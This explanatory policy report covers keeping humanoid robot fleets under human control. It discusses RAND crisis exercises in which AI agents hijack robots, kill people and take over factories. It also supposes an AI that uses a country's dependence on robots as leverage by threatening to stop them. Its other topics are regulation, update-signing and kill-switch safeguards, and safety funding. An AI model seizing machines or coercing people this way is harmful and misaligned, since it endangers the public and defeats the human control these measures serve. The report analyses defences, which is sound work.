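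RAND's crisis exercises about a cyberattack on robots and other machines give some idea of how a government might respond. In the scenario Smith and colleagues describe, the attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Within a week, the AI agents behind it have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

In all four exercises, participants doubted that the United States could shut down all the affected kinds of machine. They wanted to stop the riskiest ones and keep the rest running. To do that, officials would need to know which machines were in use and where, and get help from the companies that made and ran them. Some participants wanted physical shutdown switches built into machines, because a software command might not stop a hijacked machine.

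Many of those companies might be abroad. Chinese makers accounted for more than 97 per cent of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 (TechNode, *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments*, 2026). In a crisis, American officials might therefore have to ask Chinese companies to stop robots even while suspecting China. Participants in every exercise wanted a back channel to Beijing for dealing with an AI out of human control.

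Participants also worried about the side effects of a shutdown. In two of the exercises, they discussed what the public should do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others warned that this could worsen the crisis and wreck equipment needed to end it. They reached no agreement, so people might get conflicting advice in a real emergency unless the government settled the question beforehand.

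Participants also considered attacking the AI itself, with ideas ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics with a burst of energy. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines the most extreme options, including a high-altitude pulse and a shutdown of the global internet. These measures would be far out of proportion to the threat from a few thousand humanoids whose batteries last two hours.

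Each exercise lasted only two hours, and 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The scenario also assumed that the AI had already spread worldwide, which made a successful shutdown look less likely from the start. Knowing where the robots are and whom to call to stop them would still be valuable even if that scenario is unlikely.

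### When people depend on the robots

Switching off a fleet that runs hospitals or delivers food could harm the people who depend on it, even if every stop button worked. Suppose a food warehouse needs 1,000 hours of work a day. If robots do 200 of those hours, the human staff can make up the loss by working a quarter longer. If robots do 800, the staff could double their hours and complete only 40 per cent of the work.

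Hiring more people might not solve the problem quickly. Alt and colleagues point out that when machines take over a process, people lose the practical knowledge to run or repair it. Companies may also redesign their buildings around robots, with shelves too high or aisles too narrow for people. Alt and colleagues compare this to cities built around cars, which planners have found very hard to change back. Vermeer and colleagues warn that, after an attack by robots, too few people might have the skills to restore damaged services.

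Officials who depended on the fleet would also need stronger evidence before ordering a shutdown. Suppose a hostile fleet would do $10 billion of damage if nobody switched it off. If a shutdown costs $100 million, it is worth ordering once the chance that the fleet is hostile exceeds 1 per cent (100 million ÷ 10 billion). If it costs $4 billion because food deliveries stop, the chance has to exceed 40 per cent. A fleet with more important work could also do more damage, which would lower this threshold. But in a crisis like the one in RAND's exercises, officials might spend days unsure whether they faced an accident, a foreign attack or an AI out of human control, while the robots kept working.

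An AI could exploit this dependence without making the robots attack anyone. If it controlled a fleet that a country needed for food or medical care, it could threaten to stop the robots itself. The emergency stop would then be useless, because people would want the robots to keep working. To resist the threat, they would need other machines, enough trained workers or large stocks of essential goods. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

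Switching off part of the fleet would be less disruptive than stopping all of it. A hospital could halt the robots that deliver laundry and keep the ones that deliver medicine. That would work if only the laundry robots were faulty, but if every robot ran the same compromised model, the AI would still control the robots the hospital needs most.

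## Which laws and designs would keep robot fleets under human control?

The main US measures of 2026 restrict where robots come from, but none limits how many robots one company can command. EU law does more to prevent hacking, but it also leaves makers in control of their fleets. Better designs for robots and update systems could reduce that control, but they would mean slower fixes, weaker robots or more testing.

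### American rules on foreign robots

The broadest American restriction came on 28 July 2026, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced humanoids, robot dogs and other mobile robots to its Covered List. Equipment on the list can't receive new FCC approvals, which most electronic devices need before a company can import or sell them. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes the security finding behind the decision, that hostile parties could spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots".

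The agencies were therefore worried about control as well as spying, but the restriction does little about robots already on the market. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), it applies only to new models. Companies can keep importing and selling approved models, owners can keep using them, and federal purchases are not affected. Unitree told investors that its main products were still authorised but its future models might not be (Ma, 2026, *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*).

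*Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the restriction as widely understood to target Chinese technology. But the restriction depends on where a robot is made, so it also covers American companies that build their robots abroad. Producers can ask the Department of War for an exemption. Applicants must disclose their ownership, parts and software, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), and commit to moving production to the United States, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Reviewing the software could reveal a dangerous control channel, but moving the factory would not by itself change who can send the robots new software.

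Congress has considered narrower bans on government use. In March 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from buying ground robots from companies based in or controlled by China and certain other countries. The U.S. Senate's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026) would also bar anyone from spending federal grants on such robots and require agencies to stop operating them a year after the bill became law.

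One of the bill's exemptions would let four departments, including Defense and Homeland Security, use a Chinese robot in the national interest if they altered it so that it could no longer exchange data with its foreign maker and posed no cybersecurity risk. The alteration would cut off the maker's control channels and leave the robot working, but the department would need another way to get security fixes.

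The House of Representatives has also passed a defence bill that would bar the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoids linked to foreign adversaries. Chen explains in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* that the bill leaves out the GUARD Act's wider provisions on commercial sales. The FCC has since restricted those sales by another route. A new draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December 2026, and the ban was not yet law on that date.

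The United States may impose new tariffs on imported robots. After the Commerce Department found that imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts threatened national security, the White House issued a proclamation on 28 October, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026). It sets no new tariffs yet and allows until 26 April 2027 for talks with trading partners, according to *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (Sun, 2026). Tariffs could change which robots Americans buy, but they wouldn't limit a manufacturer's access to robots it has already sold.

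These American measures deal with access and supply. They depend on where a robot was made or where its maker is based, not on how many robots the maker can command. None of them sets rules on how a robot must avoid hurting someone.

### Rules in Europe and China

The EU regulates robots as products, wherever the maker is based. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers products that connect to a network. Their makers must fix security flaws during the support period and, where suitable, install security updates automatically unless the owner opts out or postpones them. These rules should make it harder for an intruder to take over a fleet, but they do not limit what a maker can do with its own access.

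The EU's Machinery Regulation mainly addresses injuries caused by a single machine, but it also requires that a connection to a remote device not make the machine hazardous. The AI Act adds duties such as human oversight for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Neither law limits how many robots one company can control. Perlo and colleagues found in 2025 that the two laws overlapped in confusing ways.

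The international standards body ISO has a project, ISO 25785-1, on the safety of industrial robots that must actively balance to stay upright. It addresses a gap in existing standards, but it covers only the safety of individual robots, so one hostile controller could still command a whole fleet of robots that meet the standard.

A government can cap the size of a fleet, as China did when it barred companies from adding driverless vehicles after Baidu's taxis stopped together in Wuhan. A similar rule for humanoids could limit a manufacturer to, say, 10,000 connected robots until it showed that it could stop them all safely. The manufacturer would lose sales in the meantime, and might split into several companies to evade the limit.

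Perlo and colleagues recommend mandatory testing and certification, but they note that existing rules fit poorly with robots that act autonomously and keep learning. Software updates create a similar difficulty. If certification takes three months and the maker releases a new version every two weeks, the certified version will be about six releases behind by the time it is approved. A regulator would have to certify the maker's process for releasing updates or limit what an update can change without a new test.

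### Would excluding foreign makers help?

The strongest reason to exclude Chinese makers is that the Chinese government could order or pressure them to hand over access to their robots, and American courts could do little about it. The U.S. government also couldn't count on these companies' help in an emergency. *As Chinese Robotics Industry Surges, Senate Considers Limited Federal Procurement Ban* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, warns that China is trying to dominate the world robot market and gain a possible military advantage. It calls the Senate bill a strong potential first step.

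Early exclusion is also cheaper, because makers have sold few humanoids outside China so far. Replacing a few thousand robots used mostly for research and shows is much easier than replacing half a million that stock warehouses.

But exclusion removes only one government's possible access. An American maker would have its own update channel, which a dishonest manager, an intruder or an AI agent could also misuse. American robots can have serious flaws too, as the Vision 60 robot dog did.

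Excluding foreign makers could concentrate control. Suppose five foreign makers each have 10,000 robots in a country, and two domestic makers each have 25,000. If the domestic makers replace all the foreign robots and split the new sales equally, each will have 50,000, doubling the largest fleet under one company's control.

Whether excluding foreign companies makes a coup harder depends on who is plotting it. Exclusion would help against a foreign government that wanted to use the robots during a crisis. It could make things worse if the plotter were the country's own leader, who could pressure domestic companies much more easily than foreign ones.

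An important advantage of domestic makers is that lawmakers can inspect them and punish them for breaking the rules, but this helps little unless there are rules about fleet control. A government could also impose such rules on foreign makers as a condition of sale, for example by requiring an independent local company to hold one of the keys that sign updates.

Exclusion can hinder research. Chinese analysts told the state-run Global Times that the FCC's restrictions could slow American robotics. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but many laboratories do buy cheap Unitree robots. Building replacements in America would also take time. Sun calculates that American output of machine tools, which make precise metal parts, would have to grow by 63 to 83 per cent to replace imports.

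### Fast patches or careful updates?

The FCC ran into a conflict between blocking foreign control and keeping robots secure. Under rules it adopted in October 2025, a maker can't change approved equipment, including its software, once that kind of equipment is on the Covered List. Adding robots to the list would therefore have stopped security fixes for robots that Americans already owned.

The agency therefore suspended this part of the rules for the robots on the same day that it restricted them. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows, until at least 1 January 2029, updates to approved robots that protect consumers, including security patches and changes that keep the robots working with other systems. The agency had already made the same exception for drones and routers because blocking patches could itself create security risks,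 according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers*.

The waiver lets makers keep sending software updates, which are the easiest way a maker could commandeer its robots. Less significant updates generally need no filing with the FCC, so a maker can send them without any official checking them first. But blocking updates would almost certainly have left robots with unpatched flaws, and researchers have found many flaws in Unitree's robots. The FCC's decision to accept the risk of a hostile maker instead seems reasonable for a small fleet.

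How long a maker should spend testing a patch depends on how quickly attackers are exploiting the flaw. Suppose attackers take over 1 per cent of the unpatched robots in a fleet of 100,000 each day. If the maker tests the patch for ten days, attackers will take over about 9,600 robots (1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%). If it skips the test, a bad patch could disable or subvert all 100,000. The test is worth the wait only if there is more than a 9.6 per cent chance that the patch is bad and the test would catch it.

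If attackers take over only 0.1 per cent of the robots a day, they gain about 1,000 robots during the delay, and the test is worthwhile once the chance of a bad patch exceeds 1 per cent. Delaying an update that adds a dance routine or a new household chore does almost no harm, so makers have little excuse for sending new features to every robot at once.

A maker could keep a fast route for emergencies that can only switch off vulnerable functions. Unitree might have used such a route to turn off Bluetooth setup on its robots while it prepared a fix. An intruder who got into this route could switch off functions across the fleet but couldn't give the robots new orders. Flaws in functions that a robot can't do without would still need new code. The maker would also have to test the route itself carefully, since CrowdStrike's crash came from small files that it had treated as safe to send quickly.

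### What other safeguards would cost

| Safeguard | What it could prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Several people approve each update | one thief, insider or AI agent changing the fleet | slower releases |
| Staged release | an obvious fault reaching every robot | slower fixes |
| Owners can delay or refuse updates | a maker changing every robot at will | some robots keep old flaws |
| Operation without the cloud | a failed or hijacked server directing every robot | more computing on board and less monitoring |
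| Stop circuit separate from the software | altered software ignoring a stop command | a humanoid may fall |
| Hardware limits on force and speed | serious injuries | weaker and slower robots |
| Different AI models within a fleet | one fault affecting every robot | more training and testing |

Requiring several approvals adds a lot of protection and only a small delay. Suppose five employees hold keys for signing updates, and each key has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year. If any one key is enough, the chance that a thief can sign an update is about 5 per cent. If three are needed, the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. If each employee is available 90 per cent of the time, at least three will be available 99 per cent of the time, so the maker can still act quickly.

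The calculation assumes that the thefts are independent, but one intruder on a system that all five people use might get every key. The employees might also approve an update without reading it, especially if an AI wrote it and its previous 500 updates were fine. None of this restrains a maker whose managers agree to misuse the fleet. Preventing that would require at least one approval from outside the company, perhaps from a regulator or a group of large customers, who would need the skill to examine the software.

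A right to delay updates would give owners some protection from the maker. If the owners of 30,000 robots in a fleet of 100,000 wait a week, and someone discovers a malicious update within days, those robots will escape it. But they will also get security fixes a week late. Makers could reduce this problem by releasing fixes separately from new features, but they would have more to test. With four optional features, there would be 16 possible combinations.

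Robots that work without the cloud need a more powerful onboard computer, which drains the battery faster. If a robot's body uses 400 watts and its battery holds 1,000 watt-hours, it can run for two and a half hours. Adding a 100-watt computer cuts that to two hours. The maker also loses some of its ability to notice misuse. Even without the cloud, a robot is independent of its maker only if the owner can also refuse updates.

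A stop circuit is safest if it is independent of the robot's main computer. A button or a separate radio receiver could open a switch between the battery and the motors, and no software update could close it again. The same circuit could connect each motor's wires together, which makes the motor resist being turned. The robot would then sink instead of collapsing, though it might still fall on someone. A radio version would also need protection against pranksters and thieves, who could otherwise make robots fall in the street.

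Hardware limits could make a hijacked robot less dangerous. Slowing a 35 kg robot from two metres a second to one cuts its kinetic energy from 70 joules to 17.5. A circuit that limited the current to the motors could also limit their force. But useful work needs force too. Atlas can briefly lift 50 kg, which takes about 490 newtons, and a limit low enough to make its arms gentle would prevent that. Limits on the legs could cause more falls, because humanoids use powerful motors to recover from a stumble. Strict limits probably make the most sense for the arms of robots that work near people and don't lift much. Robots with these limits could still block a corridor, so the limits do more to prevent injury than to reduce an AI's control of a fleet.

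Running a fleet on several AI models makes it less likely that the whole fleet will fail, but more likely that part of it will. If each model has a 1 per cent chance of a serious fault in a year, a fleet that runs one model has a 1 per cent chance of failing completely. If the fleet is divided equally among four models, the chance that at least one fails is nearly 4 per cent, but each failure affects only a quarter of the robots. All four would fail in the same year only once in 100 million years if the faults were independent.

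The four models probably wouldn't be independent, because developers often start from similar models and train them on similar data. And if one company can replace all four through the same update channel, an intruder in that channel could take over the whole fleet. Customers would get more protection by buying from several makers. A hospital could then switch off its laundry robots without worrying that the ones delivering medicine had the same fault, though it would have to pay for two sets of spare parts and train staff on both systems.

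### Who pays for safety research?

Many of these safeguards limit the damage after a robot's AI has gone wrong. Researchers also want to make the AI itself safer, but the Physical AI Safety Institute calculates that dedicated funding for the safety of robot foundation models "rounds to zero". By the institute's count, companies building these models and humanoids had raised more than $18.7 billion by mid-2026.

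The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. More than half of the money went to humanoid companies, which also have to pay for motors and factories. Another $1.23 billion went to World Labs, whose models have uses outside robotics. Robot makers also employ engineers to prevent accidents, and their salaries don't count as dedicated safety funding. The institute is itself asking for donations. But even if only a tenth of the $18.7 billion went to AI models, 1 per cent of that would be $18.7 million, a large sum for a field with almost no dedicated funding.

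Companies can reply that unsafe robots won't sell. The institute accepts this for frequent failures but doubts that the market will deal with rarer dangers. It argues that chatbot companies have failed to prevent many harms from their products. Buyers may demand more from a machine in their home, but they can't easily judge one whose software may change after they buy it. It is also often unclear who is legally responsible when something goes wrong.

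Buyers also have little reason to pay for protection against harm to other people. Suppose a fleet of 100,000 robots has a 1 per cent chance of being hijacked and doing $1 billion of damage, nine-tenths of it to people who don't own a robot. The expected damage is $10 million, or $100 per robot, but the owners' share is only $10 per robot. A safeguard that costs $50 per robot and prevents the hijacking would save more than it costs, but owners who thought only of themselves would not pay for it.

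The institute thinks researchers could make progress quickly by adapting methods from other fields. Some have already changed a robot model's behaviour by adjusting its internal workings, a technique first developed for language models. Others are extending the mathematics that engineers use to keep simpler machines within safe limits. Many researchers lack the robots, simulators and computing power for this work, so the institute plans 12-week fellowships that would provide all three. One proposed topic is the security of whole fleets, including what happens when someone compromises a shared model or update channel.

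Perlo and colleagues want more research and clearer liability laws. If makers had to pay for the harm their robots did to strangers, the $50 safeguard would become worth buying. But a maker can't pay more than it owns, so liability would give it less reason to prevent a disaster big enough to bankrupt it. Lawmakers could require insurance, though insurers would struggle to price a kind of accident that has never happened.
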